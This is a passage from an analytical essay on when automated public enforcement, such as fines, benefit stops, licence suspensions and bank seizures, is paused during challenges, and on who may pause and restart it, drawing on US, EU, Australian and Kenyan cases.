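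The judge's distinction would be useful in enforcement. A transport authority that wants to lift the pause on a licence suspension should have to show that the particular driver is dangerous, rather than that road safety is important.

### Disputed data under the GDPR

Article 18 of the GDPR provides something close to a pause, although the regulation's safeguards for automated decisions do not include one. A person who disputes the accuracy of their personal data can require the organisation to restrict its use of the data while it checks them. During that time the organisation may store the data but otherwise use them only with the person's consent, for legal claims, to protect someone else's rights or for an important public interest. It must tell the person before it lifts the restriction.

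If the woman whose housing benefit stopped over a mistaken salary entry used Article 18, the agency would have to stop relying on the entry while it checked it, unless an exception applied. This could prevent a second program from using the entry to calculate a debt. It would probably not restart her payments, because the system has already ended her entitlement and Article 18 restricts only the use of the data. An agency might also argue that preventing benefit fraud is an important public interest, and member states can limit the right by statute. Article 18 is therefore most useful before the system has acted, or between automated steps.

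### Goldberg, Mathews and Dixon

The US Supreme Court has considered several times whether the Constitution requires a hearing before the government takes something away. If the person has to request the hearing and nothing changes until it is over, everyone who asks in time in effect gets an automatic pause.

Before *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City could end welfare payments after a caseworker and a senior official had reviewed the file. Recipients could object in writing, but could appear before an independent official only after the payments had stopped. The Supreme Court required a hearing before payments stopped, where recipients could speak and question the witnesses against them. It acknowledged the expense but thought the state could limit it by holding hearings quickly. Justice Black predicted in dissent that officials would respond by investigating new applicants for much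 longer before paying them anything. An agency could do this, which would shift the wait from current recipients to applicants.

*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) went the other way. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefit after a state agency reviewed a questionnaire and reports from his doctors. The Court set out three factors that American judges still use:

1. the private interest that the action affects;
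2. the risk of a wrongful decision under the existing procedure, and how much an additional safeguard would probably reduce it;
3. the government's interest, including the expense and administrative work that the safeguard would involve.

The Court held that Eldridge was not entitled to a hearing before the payments stopped. Disability benefits are not based on financial need, so the Court assumed that recipients would often have other resources or could apply for welfare. It also considered medical reports more reliable than the judgements about a person's conduct and honesty that often decide welfare cases. Eldridge had been able to see the evidence and answer it in writing.

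In *Dixon v. Love*, the Court applied the three factors to the Illinois truck driver who had lost his licence under the points system. Each point came from a traffic conviction that he could have contested in court. He did not dispute the record and wanted a hearing mainly to ask for leniency. An additional hearing would therefore have prevented few errors. Waiting for it would also have kept a driver with a bad record on the road.

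| | *Goldberg* | *Mathews* | *Dixon* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss during the wait | Money for food and rent | Payments that do not depend on need | The right to drive |
| Main evidence | A caseworker's findings | Medical reports | Court convictions |
| Harm of waiting | Payments the state may not recover | The same, and many more hearings | A dangerous driver on the road |
| Hearing before the action | Required | Not required | Not required |

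Most of the difference between *Goldberg* and *Dixon* is easy to defend. *Mathews* is harder to defend because the Court judged the hardship of disability recipients as a group. Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that the bank had foreclosed on Eldridge's home and his furniture had been repossessed, so he, his wife and their children slept in one bed. The majority itself noted that recipients waited more than a year after their payments stopped for a ruling based on a hearing. Since 1983, Congress has let people in Eldridge's position keep their benefits during the early stages of an appeal if they ask within ten days of the notice.

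An earlier licence case, *Bell v. Burson* (1971), is particularly relevant to Kenya's plan to suspend licences over unpaid fines. Georgia suspended the licences of uninsured drivers after an accident unless they deposited enough money to cover the damage claimed. The Supreme Court ruled that the state first had to hold a hearing on whether the driver was likely to be liable. In *Dixon*, the Court explained that Georgia's only aim had been to secure payment, whereas Illinois wanted unsafe drivers off the road. The purpose of a suspension, preventing accidents or collecting money, can therefore affect whether a hearing must come first.

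Automation can also weaken the reasoning in *Dixon*. Illinois had a reliable record because courts had produced it. If a camera system adds points without any court or official examining the offence, nobody has yet heard the driver's side, and the risk of error depends entirely on the cameras and the registration data. De Bellis makes a related point about benefits in *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions*, which compares eleven legal systems. American courts are less likely to find a violation of due process if an algorithm flags a suspected fraudster and gives them a chance to provide documents than if it demands repayment immediately.

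### Why an automatic pause helps people in hardship

A pause on request protects only people who know it exists and manage to ask for it. Someone who has just lost their income may also be looking for a loan, negotiating with a landlord and caring for children. The people who most urgently need a pause are therefore often the least able to prepare a good application for one.

There is little direct data on how many people request a pause, but few people seem to pursue even the challenge itself very far. In *Mathews*, the parties disagreed about the overturn rate, which was 58.6 per cent among people who appealed beyond the agency's internal reconsideration, but reversals at that stage amounted to only 3.3 per cent of all adverse decisions. If both figures count the same reversals, only about one person in eighteen appealed that far. Appeals were more common in the survey of social media users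 that Lyons and colleagues discuss, where 230 people appealed, nearly as many as chose not to. Neither source counts people who challenged a decision but failed to request a pause, so it is unknown how many would miss out if they had to apply for one separately.

Software can easily apply an automatic pause when a challenge is made online, because the program that records the challenge can also block the next payment deadline or wage deduction. Pausing is harder when the challenge comes on paper. The National Taxpayer Advocate (2022), whose independent office within the IRS represents taxpayers' interests, described how the agency's computers kept sending collection notices while taxpayers' replies lay unprocessed for months. She asked the IRS to defer all collection until 45 days after it had dealt with the substance of a reply. A pause that started only when an official read the letter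 would have left those taxpayers unprotected, so the pause has to start when the letter arrives.

An automatic pause also gives the agency a reason to hurry, if it starts early enough. In several of the systems De Bellis compares, including Germany, France and the Netherlands, a taxpayer must go through the authority's own review before a court will hear the case. Scholars she cites value this stage for catching errors in automated decisions early. The pause therefore needs to start when the taxpayer files the internal objection, rather than at the lawsuit, which may follow months later.

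### How many people would file just to gain time?

The incentive to abuse a pause depends on what the person gains from it. Delaying a fine of 60 for 40 weeks is worth less than 5 to someone who pays 10 per cent interest a year on other debts. Keeping a benefit of 100 a week for the same period brings in 4,000, although the agency may later reclaim the money. A dangerous driver who keeps a licence for 40 weeks gains driving time that no authority can take back.

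Massachusetts suspended the licences of drivers who refused a breath test after an arrest for drunk driving. In *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979), a Supreme Court majority allowed the suspension to take effect before a hearing, partly because it worried that drivers would otherwise have a reason to refuse the test and then demand a hearing to gain time. The majority was predicting how drivers would behave, but the prediction was plausible.

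GAO examined appeals that the IRS closed in 2004 against tax levies and liens (legal claims on a debtor's property). According to Accounting Today's *GAO gives good marks to IRS appeals office*, an estimated 5 per cent of taxpayers raised frivolous arguments. About 27 per cent, roughly five times as many, obtained a different outcome, including a negotiated payment arrangement. The appeals office upheld the collection action in about 60 per cent of cases.

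The 5 per cent probably understates attempts to gain time, because someone with a reasonable argument may still mainly want to delay payment. GAO also found that people asked for payment arrangements without submitting financial documents or filing the tax returns they needed to qualify. Some were no doubt stalling and others were disorganised, but the file may not show which. The 27 per cent is not an error rate, since a person who obtains an instalment plan may owe the full amount.

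Parking fines in England suggest that an automatic pause need not lead to many more appeals. A council cannot add the 50 per cent surcharge while a motorist's appeal to the independent tribunal is pending. Appeals are also free, yet well under 1 per cent of parking penalties reach the tribunal. Many more motorists challenge the penalty with the council first, but councils still collect fines under this rule.

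A pause can also harm the person it protects. If a family keeps receiving 100 a week for eight weeks and then loses its challenge, it may owe 800 that it has already spent on rent. Tax debts may keep accruing interest during a hearing. Some people will reasonably prefer to do without the money, especially if they suspect the agency is right. An automatic pause should therefore come with a clear explanation of what the person might have to repay and a simple way to decline the pause.

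### Deadlines, minimum showings and danger

A short filing deadline is the most common way to prevent abuse, but it works poorly because someone who wants to delay payment will watch the date carefully. The people who miss it are more likely to be ill, away from home or unable to understand the letter. The woman in the housing benefit example filed 24 days after the notice and 14 days after her payments stopped. Under Medicaid's deadlines, she would have been two weeks late for an automatic pause and four days late for a discretionary one. She would have met the IRS's 30-day deadline.

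A longer deadline does not help if the notice is unclear or never arrives. The IRS sends millions of notices a year that correct supposed arithmetic errors in tax returns. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *Improve Assessment and Collection Procedures* (2024) reports that these notices often do not explain the correction and that some never arrive, although taxpayers who miss the 60-day deadline generally lose the right to dispute it. The National Taxpayer Advocate later reported that Congress passed a law in late 2025 to make the notices clearer. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *Purple Book* (2026) recommends giving taxpayers abroad more time to request a levy hearing.

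Agencies sometimes take longer to forward a challenge than they give people to file one. According to *The Timeliness of Processing Taxpayer Requests for Appeals Review of Collection Decisions*, IRS collection staff in the 2003 fiscal year held hearing requests for an average of 112 days before passing them to the appeals office. Taxpayers had 30 days to make the request. If forwarding takes that long, shortening the filing deadline from 30 days to 10 will do little to reduce the total delay.

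It is better to let people file late and pause enforcement from the day they file. They still bear the consequences of the weeks they missed, but they are protected for the rest of the dispute.

Requiring a minimum showing addresses abuse more directly, because it concerns the content of the challenge. It works if the agency asks for something an honest person can easily provide. "I had sold the car" or "that was back pay, not my regular salary" is enough to identify a possible error. French applicants must give substantial grounds for illegality, which is much harder because it requires some knowledge of the law.

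GAO's experience with the IRS suggests treating disputes about whether a person owes the money differently from requests for easier terms. GAO proposed requiring people who want a payment arrangement to submit financial documents, and giving them a reasonable time beyond the 30 days to collect them. It later closed the recommendation, noting that Congress had not changed the law to allow this by September 2012. But in December 2006, two months after GAO's report, Congress allowed the IRS to disregard hearing requests based on arguments the IRS has listed as frivolous. A published list is a fairly safe filter, because the agency cannot add a new argument to it after reading a challenge it wants to reject. Letting software reject challenges because they resemble earlier unsuccessful ones would be much riskier, since a fault that affects thousands of people produces thousands of similar challenges.

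An exception for danger is necessary, but agencies have a reason to use it too often. As a safeguard, *DTH* suggests requiring evidence about the particular case. Germany also requires written reasons and lets a court restore the pause. The reviewer has to act quickly. If a court takes eight weeks to decide whether lifting a pause was justified, and the pause stays lifted in the meantime, the effect is the same as having no pause. Somebody should also check that the agency observes the pauses that remain. In the United States, Congress has assigned this task for tax levies to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), whose audits include *Fiscal Year 2025 Statutory Review of Collection Due Process* (2025).

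### A default for four actions

These considerations support the following defaults:

| Enforcement action | When someone challenges it | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Parking fine | Automatic pause of the fine and all late charges | A repeated challenge on grounds already rejected |
| Benefit stop | Automatic pause, which the claimant can decline | Specific evidence of identity fraud, with review within three days |
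| Licence suspension for dangerous driving | No automatic pause, but a ruling on request within a week | Automatic pause if no court or official has examined the offences |
| Seizure of a bank balance | Automatic pause of the seizure | A short freeze if there is evidence that the debtor is moving the money |

Enforcement of a parking fine should pause automatically when a motorist challenges it, because the delay does almost no harm and officials would spend more time deciding on individual pauses than most of them are worth. The pause has to cover late charges and any lockout from online services. Otherwise a motorist with a good defence might pay just to avoid them.

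Whether to pause a benefit stop automatically is a closer decision than *Goldberg* suggests. In the weighing formula, the family with a one-in-four chance of being right did better with a pause only if there was a real risk that it would lose its home before the review ended. An agency that reliably decides within four weeks therefore has a reasonable argument for pausing only on request. But few agencies can promise this, and they rarely know a family's eviction date when they stop the payments, so an automatic pause is the safer default. Claimants should have 30 days' notice before the stop takes effect. If they challenge it after that, payments should restart from the day the challenge arrives.

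A suspension for dangerous driving should stay in force by default during a challenge because other road users are also at risk. If courts have already convicted the driver of several serious offences, as in *Dixon*, a further hearing will seldom reveal a mistake. The driver should still be able to get a quick ruling on a mistaken identity or a clerical error. A suspension based only on camera records should not begin until an official has checked them, which the authority can do before it sends the notice. A suspension for unpaid fines is debt collection and should pause automatically. Most of the 300,000 suspensions that NTSA announced appear to be of this kind, although a first batch of 30,000 for speeding may have a better safety justification.

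Seizing a bank balance can take the money for rent and food in a single transaction, so the agency should give 30 days' notice and wait if the debtor files a challenge. A dishonest debtor could empty the account during those 30 days. Where an agency has evidence of this, it can freeze the disputed amount without taking it, leave enough for living costs and justify the freeze to an independent reviewer within a few days. American banks already hold levied money for 21 days before paying it to the IRS. If a notice went to an old address, those three weeks may be the account holder's first chance to object.

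## Who may pause one case, a group of cases or the whole system?

An automatic pause protects only the person who files a challenge. Others with the same mistake in their files go without their payments because they never complained, so somebody needs the power to pause enforcement for them too. Somebody must also be able to pause actions that a challenge doesn't stop by default, such as a suspension for dangerous driving.

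### What each decider knows

A caseworker who learns by phone that a landlord will evict a family on Friday can pause the case that afternoon if the software has a hold function. But caseworkers see only their own files and may not notice that colleagues keep finding the same mistake. They also have an incentive to refuse pauses, because they may have to explain the overpayment if they pause a correct decision to stop a benefit, but they rarely hear what happened to a family after a refusal.

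Some caseworkers have no power to pause a case. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework is a largely automated system of penalties for jobseekers who miss appointments or other obligations. In the most serious cases, an official decided whether the jobseeker had a reasonable excuse. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the system cancelled the payment as soon as the official recorded that there was no such excuse, so the official never decided whether cancellation was appropriate. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) concludes from European rulings that human review does not satisfy the GDPR's rules on automated decisions if the reviewer has no authority to depart from the system's output.

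The head of an agency can stop every case within a day if the law allows it. American agencies may postpone their own actions during a court case when they find that justice requires it. In Australia, the statute required the responsible department to reduce or cancel the payment after repeated unexcused failures until April 2022, so a pause would probably have been unlawful. An amendment then changed the wording from "must" to "may". Agency heads receive legal advice, error reports and complaint figures, but seldom see an eviction letter. They also have the most to lose from a pause, because it can lead to compensation claims and awkward questions from politicians, and pausing fines reduces revenue.

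An ombudsman has no revenue to protect and can compare cases across agencies. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that 46 per cent of the people whose payments the system had unlawfully cancelled were First Nations people, who made up about 16 per cent of those using the service. A caseworker looking at a single file could not have seen this disparity. However, an ombudsman can usually only recommend a pause, and investigations take time. The Australian investigation became public in February 2025 and produced its first report in August.

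Tribunals and courts hear from both sides and can rule within days if a case is urgent. They depend on what the parties bring them, and a single applicant can rarely show how many other people the same fault affects. Different judges may also rule differently on the same system, as they did in Kenya.

The software supplier often knows the most about a fault. Its engineers can list every record that went through a faulty rule and switch the rule off within minutes, perhaps for several agencies at once. But the supplier doesn't know who is entitled to what. It may also earn money for as long as the system runs, and stopping the system means admitting that something is wrong.

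An agency's own programmers can be in a similar position. In April 2020, the Australian department's IT staff found an error that kept jobseekers in the strictest penalty phase for too long, but they evidently could not stop the penalties themselves. The department released a fix more than two years later. By its count, this error and a second one affected 1,165 people.

The following division of powers would fit what each decider knows and wants:

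| Decider | One case | A group with the same fault | The whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Pause at once | Report the pattern | Report the pattern |
| Head of the agency | Leave to caseworkers | Pause the same day | Pause the same day |
| Ombudsman | Recommend a pause | Order a pause of up to two weeks | Recommend a pause |
| Tribunal | Pause within days | Pause if its statute allows | Refer to a court |
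| Court | Pause if no tribunal can | Pause after hearing the agency | Pause on strong evidence |
| Supplier | No power | Stop a proven malfunction for up to two days | Stop a proven malfunction for up to two days |

Few ombudsmen can order a pause today. Allowing them to order one for up to two weeks would force an agency head to consider the problem without letting the ombudsman run the agency. The supplier should have to tell the agency immediately when it stops anything, and should not be allowed to weigh one harm against another.

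### Ten months in Australia

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations did not change its system after the 2022 amendment because it believed the new wording only reflected existing practice. Between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, officials and software made 985 unlawful cancellation decisions affecting 964 people. Each lost four weeks of income and had to apply again.

Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising on something else. The department took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice and received a draft in March 2024. The Secretary, its top official, paused the cancellations on 4 July. If the 985 decisions were spread evenly, at about 36 a month, some 350 of them came in the nearly ten months between the discovery and the pause.

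The Commonwealth Ombudsman found it unclear whether the department should have stopped in September 2023, but found that by March 2024 it knew enough to stop. Comparing the harms supports the earlier date. Continuing to pay 36 people a month would have cost roughly A$50,000 a month, judging by what the department later repaid. Other jobseekers would still have had reason to keep their appointments, since payment suspensions and smaller penalties continued. But if the lawyers were right, people below the poverty line would wrongly go four weeks without income. Even a modest chance that the lawyers were right justified a pause while the department checked.

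The compensation paid so far also suggests that a late pause leaves much of the harm uncompensated. By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received a total of A$872,964, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman. The average of A$1,445 is about what a jobseeker receives in four weeks, so it replaces the missed payments but covers little of the irreversible harm, such as a lost tenancy.

The pause was also limited in scope. A further 45 people lost their payments automatically after 4 July under a related provision, which the Secretary did not pause until 24 September. Payment suspensions, which stop the money temporarily, continued throughout. The Australian Council of Social Service, a welfare group that campaigns against the system, counts a million of them in one year (ACOSS 2025). The department made no public announcement in July. It didn't tell the Ombudsman's office, which handles complaints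 about such errors, until late November 2024, so the office didn't know about the error for nearly five months.

### The Medicaid renewals of 2023

American officials acted faster in 2023, when a federal agency could make the states stop. During the pandemic, states could not end most people's Medicaid coverage. From April 2023 they could do so again, and they began checking whether tens of millions of people were still eligible. Federal rules require a state to first try to renew each person's coverage using data it already holds. If that fails, the state sends a form, and anyone who does not return it can lose coverage.

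Many states had programmed this check to assess whole households instead of individuals. If the data did not confirm that a parent still qualified, the system sent the family a form, and if nobody returned it, the children lost their coverage as well. But children qualify at much higher incomes than adults, so the state's own data often showed that the children were still eligible.

On 30 August 2023, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, wrote to every state and gave them two weeks to report whether they had this fault. Any state with the fault had to stop ending coverage for the people it affected, restore coverage to those who had already lost it, and repair its systems. On 21 September, the federal health department announced that 29 states and the District of Columbia had the fault and that nearly 500,000 people, many of them children,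 would get their coverage back.

That came only about three weeks after the letter, but the first states had begun ending coverage five months before it. A child with asthma who lost coverage in April could have gone all summer without an inhaler.

CMS was well placed to act. It could compare the same process in 50 states, whereas a state official might assume the household check was normal. It had not built the systems, so it had less reason to defend them. Congress had also given it new powers in December 2022 to make a state suspend such terminations and to fine a state that failed to correct its mistakes. And it could limit the pause to people affected by the fault, while states continued to remove others who no longer qualified or had not returned a necessary form.

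### How much evidence for how wide a pause?

Suppose wrongly pausing one disputed fine costs the authority 2 in collection expenses, and a wrongful fine does irreversible harm of 20. Under the weighing formula, a pause is justified if the chance that the fine is wrong is above 2 / (20 + 2), or about 9 per cent. A plausible explanation from the motorist may be enough to meet that threshold.

Now suppose the system issues 10,000 such fines a week and a court is considering whether to stop them all. Drivers would speed up, and the additional crashes might do harm worth 50,000 a week, or 5 per fine. That harm would occur whether or not a particular fine was right. Stopping the whole system is therefore justified only if

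*p* × 20 > (1 − *p*) × 2 + 5,

which means that *p* has to exceed 7/22, or 32 per cent. The court needs much better evidence than the caseworker, although the harm to each motorist is the same.

The length of a pause has a similar effect. A three-day halt risks three days of additional crashes, and whoever ordered it can reconsider it on the fourth day with the cameras' calibration records. A six-month order risks far more, so it needs much better evidence unless someone reviews it along the way.

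Canada's law on payment companies makes this trade explicit, although for an enforcement action and not a pause. In February 2026 the Bank of Canada ordered XTM, a company that distributes tips to restaurant staff, to stop its payment activities because of concerns that it had failed to safeguard clients' money. The Bank normally has to hear a company first. The Paypers' *Bank of Canada orders XTM to halt payment activities* (2026) explains that the Bank can act without a hearing if waiting would harm the public interest, but that such an order normally ends after 30 days. XTM had 14 days to respond, and the order would continue if it did not respond or failed to persuade the Bank. The same arrangement would suit a pause, because the agency would be the one that had to respond. A deadline like this is hard on a claimant, but an agency has lawyers and can be expected to answer within two weeks.

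A wide pause doesn't always need a large body of evidence, because one case can reveal a fault in code used to decide thousands. Suppose an agency stops 10,000 benefits, 400 of them because its software mistook a one-off payment for salary. If 60 per cent of those 400 stops are wrong and 5 per cent of the rest, then 720 of the 10,000 are wrong, or 7.2 per cent. An official who knows about the faulty rule would pause only the 400 stops it caused, because their error rate is above the 44 per cent threshold for the family whose review takes six weeks. An official who looks only at the 7.2 per cent average would pause nothing.

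Before a group of 400 cases can be paused, someone has to identify them. An agency that doesn't record which rule produced each decision has to choose between pausing the whole system and pausing nothing, and it will usually pause nothing.

### Who may restart?

It makes sense to let more people pause automated enforcement than restart it, just as any passenger can pull a train's emergency brake but only the crew can set the train moving again. A caseworker who finds three identical mistakes in a morning has good reason to stop the rule that produced them, but cannot test whether the programmers have fixed it. If caseworkers could also restart the rule, their managers could press them to do so before anyone had checked the repair.

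An agency head can have the repair tested but isn't a neutral judge of the result, because the agency loses money or credibility every week the pause lasts. It would be safer to require someone outside the agency to confirm the result before enforcement restarts for a group of cases or the whole system. That would be excessive for a single case, where the caseworker or a supervisor can lift the pause.

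In Australia, the departmental Secretary holds both powers. The Ombudsman recommended that the Secretary not resume the cancellations until satisfied that the errors were gone, which left the judgement to the Secretary. After reviewing the computer system, the consulting firm Deloitte found in June 2025 that it could give no assurance about the system's decisions. In an August 2026 statement, *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Secretary Simon Duggan promised that paused provisions would resume only "once I am satisfied" that the processes and IT systems would work lawfully. The department (DEWR) says that two elements restarted on 26 October 2026 and that it expects the rest to follow in early 2027.

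A week before the restart, five organisations from the department's own advisory group objected in a joint statement, published in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026). They argued that the department had not answered their questions about whether the system was lawful, and that people already waited more than three hours on the phone for help with unfair penalties. The safeguards for digital services that Parliament had required in 2022 were also still in draft. These groups want to abolish the penalties altogether, so they might have opposed any restart, but their complaint about the missing evidence does not depend on that position. Publishing a second independent review before the restart would have let outsiders check whether the repairs had worked.

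Separating the two powers leads to long wrongful pauses when the enforcement actions are mostly right, because an outside reviewer gets blamed if the next error appears a week after the restart, but hardly ever for keeping a sound system switched off. The reviewer therefore needs a deadline and should have to name the particular test that the system has failed.

### Three sets of rules, and no pause for the person affected

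Recent rules in the European Union and the United States give institutions new powers and duties to stop automated systems. They offer the person on the receiving end much less:

| Rule | What the institution can or must do | What the affected person gets |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Staff must be able to override a high-risk system or halt it, and the organisation must suspend its use if it may pose a serious risk | No pause, and no review under these articles |
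| EU Platform Work Directive | A human must take any decision to suspend a worker's account | Written reasons and a review, but no pause |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | An agency must stop using high-impact AI that does not meet minimum standards | Human review and an appeal where appropriate, but no pause |

Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or reverse an output and interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar control. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the organisation has reason to believe that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use of the whole system and inform the supplier and the supervisory authority. A claimant cannot trigger this duty. She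 can complain to the supervisory authority, but her payments stay stopped while it considers the complaint.

These duties also will not apply until December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as decisions about benefits, because the *Digital Omnibus on AI* postponed them. Even then, many enforcement systems may fall outside the Act, because its definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. A program that cancels a payment whenever an official ticks a box would probably be excluded, even if it causes serious harm.

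The Platform Work Directive covers couriers, drivers and others who find work through an app, whether or not the software counts as AI. Member states had to write it into national law by 2 December 2026. A platform may no longer let an algorithm decide to suspend or close a worker's account. The worker must receive written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect, and can ask for a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

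The account stays suspended in the meantime, so a courier who did nothing wrong can lose two weeks' earnings. Still, a human decides before the harm occurs, and two weeks is short by the standards of public appeals. The directive also bars platforms from dismissing or disciplining human overseers for overriding a system's decision. Caseworkers in public agencies could benefit from the same protection.

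In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 on federal agencies' use of AI. AI is high-impact under the memorandum if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people, for example their access to public services. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum practices for such systems, including testing, monitoring and human oversight. They must stop using systems that don't comply unless a senior official grants a waiver. People affected by a decision should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal. The memorandum doesn't cover what happens to their benefit or fine while they wait, and it doesn't bind the states, which run Medicaid and most other benefits for poor households.

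### After *Trump v. CASA*

If an American agency does not pause a faulty system, people harmed by the system can sue, but since June 2025 they have found it harder to win protection for anyone else. Several district judges had blocked President Trump's order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States, and their injunctions protected every affected child in the country. In *Trump v. CASA*, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that federal courts probably have no power to issue such universal injunctions. Justice Barrett reasoned that Congress gave the courts only the kinds of remedies that English courts of equity could grant in 1789. A judge may give the plaintiffs complete relief but may not go further to help people who did not sue.

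If a federal agency's software wrongly fines 10,000 people and one of them obtains an injunction, the agency must stop collecting from her but can keep collecting from the other 9,999. Justice Jackson warned in dissent that the government could keep acting unlawfully toward anyone who had not yet sued. When the fines are small, people may never recover their money, because hardly anyone hires a lawyer over $100.

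There are good arguments against universal injunctions. Challengers could file in several courts and needed only one sympathetic judge, while the government had to win everywhere. Kenya's transport authority could make the same complaint. A universal injunction also stops a policy for everyone based on evidence that a few plaintiffs gathered in a hurry, which conflicts with the principle that a wider pause should require more evidence.

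Courts still have several ways to protect people other than the plaintiff. One applies when a court can't protect the plaintiff without protecting others too. Barrett's example was a neighbour's loud music, which a court cannot turn down for only one household. A camera with a faulty sensor might be similar if the authority cannot tell which of the camera's fines are wrong. Usually, though, software can exempt one person's record, so a court can't protect others on this ground.

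A class action is more promising. A few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and if the judge accepts the class, an injunction can cover all of them. Two weeks after *CASA*, a federal judge in New Hampshire certified a class of children affected by the citizenship order and blocked the order for them. Members of a class must have a legal or factual question in common, and a single faulty rule in a program clearly gives them one. A class is harder to form if the errors depend on individual circumstances. Justice Alito also warned judges not to bring universal injunctions back by certifying classes too easily.

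People can also ask a court to block the agency's rule itself. Section 705 of the Administrative Procedure Act lets a court postpone an agency's action while it considers the case, as far as necessary to prevent irreparable harm. In *CASA*, the Supreme Court expressly left open whether the Act lets courts set aside a rule for everyone. Challengers can use the Act only against federal agencies, and they must identify a particular agency action to challenge. A fault that exists only in the code, and that no published rule authorises, may be harder to challenge this way. Challengers can also sue state agencies in state courts, because *CASA* concerned only the powers of federal courts.

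A recent order on immigration fines shows how much Section 705 can achieve. The Department of Homeland Security fines people who stay in the country after a final deportation order $998 a day, up to about $1.8 million. By July 2026 it had issued more than 103,000 fines worth about $84 billion. The department issued these fines on a mass scale, but it has not been shown that it automated them. According to *Trump’s $84 Billion Fine Crackdown May Have Moved Faster Than the Law* (2026), a report in the conservative outlet PJ Media, the department argued that officials assessed each case individually. The judge saw no examples of this, but a form letter without individual reasons can come from a hurried official as easily as from a computer.

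A June 2025 rule had made the fines faster to issue by abolishing the advance notice and halving the time to respond to 15 days. Two immigrants and a legal charity sued in November 2025. On 30 September 2026, Judge George O'Toole in Massachusetts issued "a stay under Section 705", according to his ruling as quoted in Financial Express' *$1.8 million fines halted*. The challengers had waited more than ten months, slightly longer than the Australian department took to pause its cancellations.

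Lost money usually does not count as irreparable harm in American courts, but O'Toole found that collecting these fines would probably make the plaintiffs insolvent. La Opinión's *Trump recibe otro revés legal* (2026) lists the consequences he had in mind, including deductions from wages and the seizure of homes and cars.

According to news reports, the stay protects everyone fined under the 2025 procedure, whether or not they sued, but the reports give different start dates for that protection. Scripps News' *Judge orders pause on collection of sky-high civil immigration fines* (2026) gives June 2025, while ABC Color's *Un juez federal bloquea las multas de Trump a inmigrantes* (2026) gives 27 July 2025. Someone fined in early July 2025 could not tell from these reports whether their fine could still be collected. The government can still impose fines through the older, slower procedure.

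Within days, the government had found a quicker way to resume the fines. On 9 October, Hindustan Times' *US immigration fines* (2026) reported that the immigration agency ICE had issued a final rule to replace the interim one. The final rule keeps the system of fines and makes one significant change to appeals, allowing some late ones when the post was slow. The judge had stayed the interim rule, so people fined under the final rule may well have to go back to court for a new pause.

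## Which step should be stopped, and how does the stop reach the machines?

A pause takes effect only once someone turns it into instructions for the software, and that person needs to know which enforcement step to stop.

### Seven steps

Most automated enforcement follows roughly the same sequence, and a pause can stop one step while the others continue:

| Step | What a pause here stops | What continues |
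|---|---|---|
| Detect | New camera readings or data matches | Every case already in the system |
| Decide | New fines, debts and benefit stops | Collection of earlier ones |
| Notify | Letters and text messages | Deadlines, unless the pause covers them too |
| Add charges | Late fees and interest | The demand for the original amount |
| Collect | Deductions and seizures | Interest and reminders |
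| Pass to third parties | Reports to debt collectors and credit agencies | Collection by the authority itself |
| Impose further sanctions | Lockouts and licence suspensions | The original fine |

One disputed fine doesn't justify stopping detection. Stopping notices is usually a mistake too, because people who never receive a letter can't challenge the action and may miss the deadline. Most irreversible harm comes from the later steps, and an authority can often stop those without giving up its claim to the money.

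US law already splits the steps this way for disputed credit card bills. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, a cardholder has 60 days from the statement to dispute a charge in writing. Until the card company resolves the dispute, it may not try to collect the disputed amount or report it to anyone as overdue. It also may not close the account or demand early repayment of other debts just because the cardholder complained. But it can collect the rest of the bill and subtract the disputed amount from the credit limit. It can also keep listing the disputed amount on statements if it explains that the cardholder need not pay it yet.

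The rule also protects cardholders who pay the undisputed part of a bill. If a cardholder disputes $2 of a $300 bill and pays the other $298 on time, the company can't charge interest on new purchases because the $2 is unpaid, even if the disputed charge turns out to be correct. Similarly, a transport authority could let a motorist who disputes only a late charge pay the fine and keep using its online services.

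### Measures short of a full stop

An authority can also reduce the harm of a step without stopping it. From lightest to heaviest, the options are:

| Measure | Enough when | Too little when |
|---|---|---|
| Record every payment for refunds | People can afford to pay and a refund restores nearly everything | Some people have to borrow or go without food |
| Hold payments in a separate account | The same, but the money might otherwise be gone by the ruling | The same |
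| Reduce the rate of collection | The household can live on what remains | Even the lower deduction forces it to borrow |
| Stop the irreversible step | One step does most of the harm, such as selling a seized car | Serious harm builds up before that step |
| Stop everything | The action is very probably wrong, or every step does harm | – |

Justice Mwamuye ordered Kenya's transport authority to record every payment, which is the lightest measure. Keeping the payments in a separate account adds protection if the authority might spend the money or owes a contractor a share of it. Neither measure makes it easier for people to pay in the meantime.

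Reducing the rate of collection does. Suppose an agency is reclaiming a disputed debt of 1,200 by deducting 60 a week from a family's benefit, and the challenge will take 20 weeks. At the full rate the family has to borrow, and the loans cost it 400 that no refund will cover. At half the rate it can almost manage, and loses only 60. If the debt is right, the agency permanently loses a tenth of whatever it has not collected by the ruling, because some people move away or become insolvent. With a one-in-four chance that the debt is wrong, the expected losses are:

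| Measure | Loss if the debt is wrong | Loss if the debt is right | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rate, with records | 400 | 0 | 100 |
| Half rate | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| No deductions | 0 | 120 | 90 |

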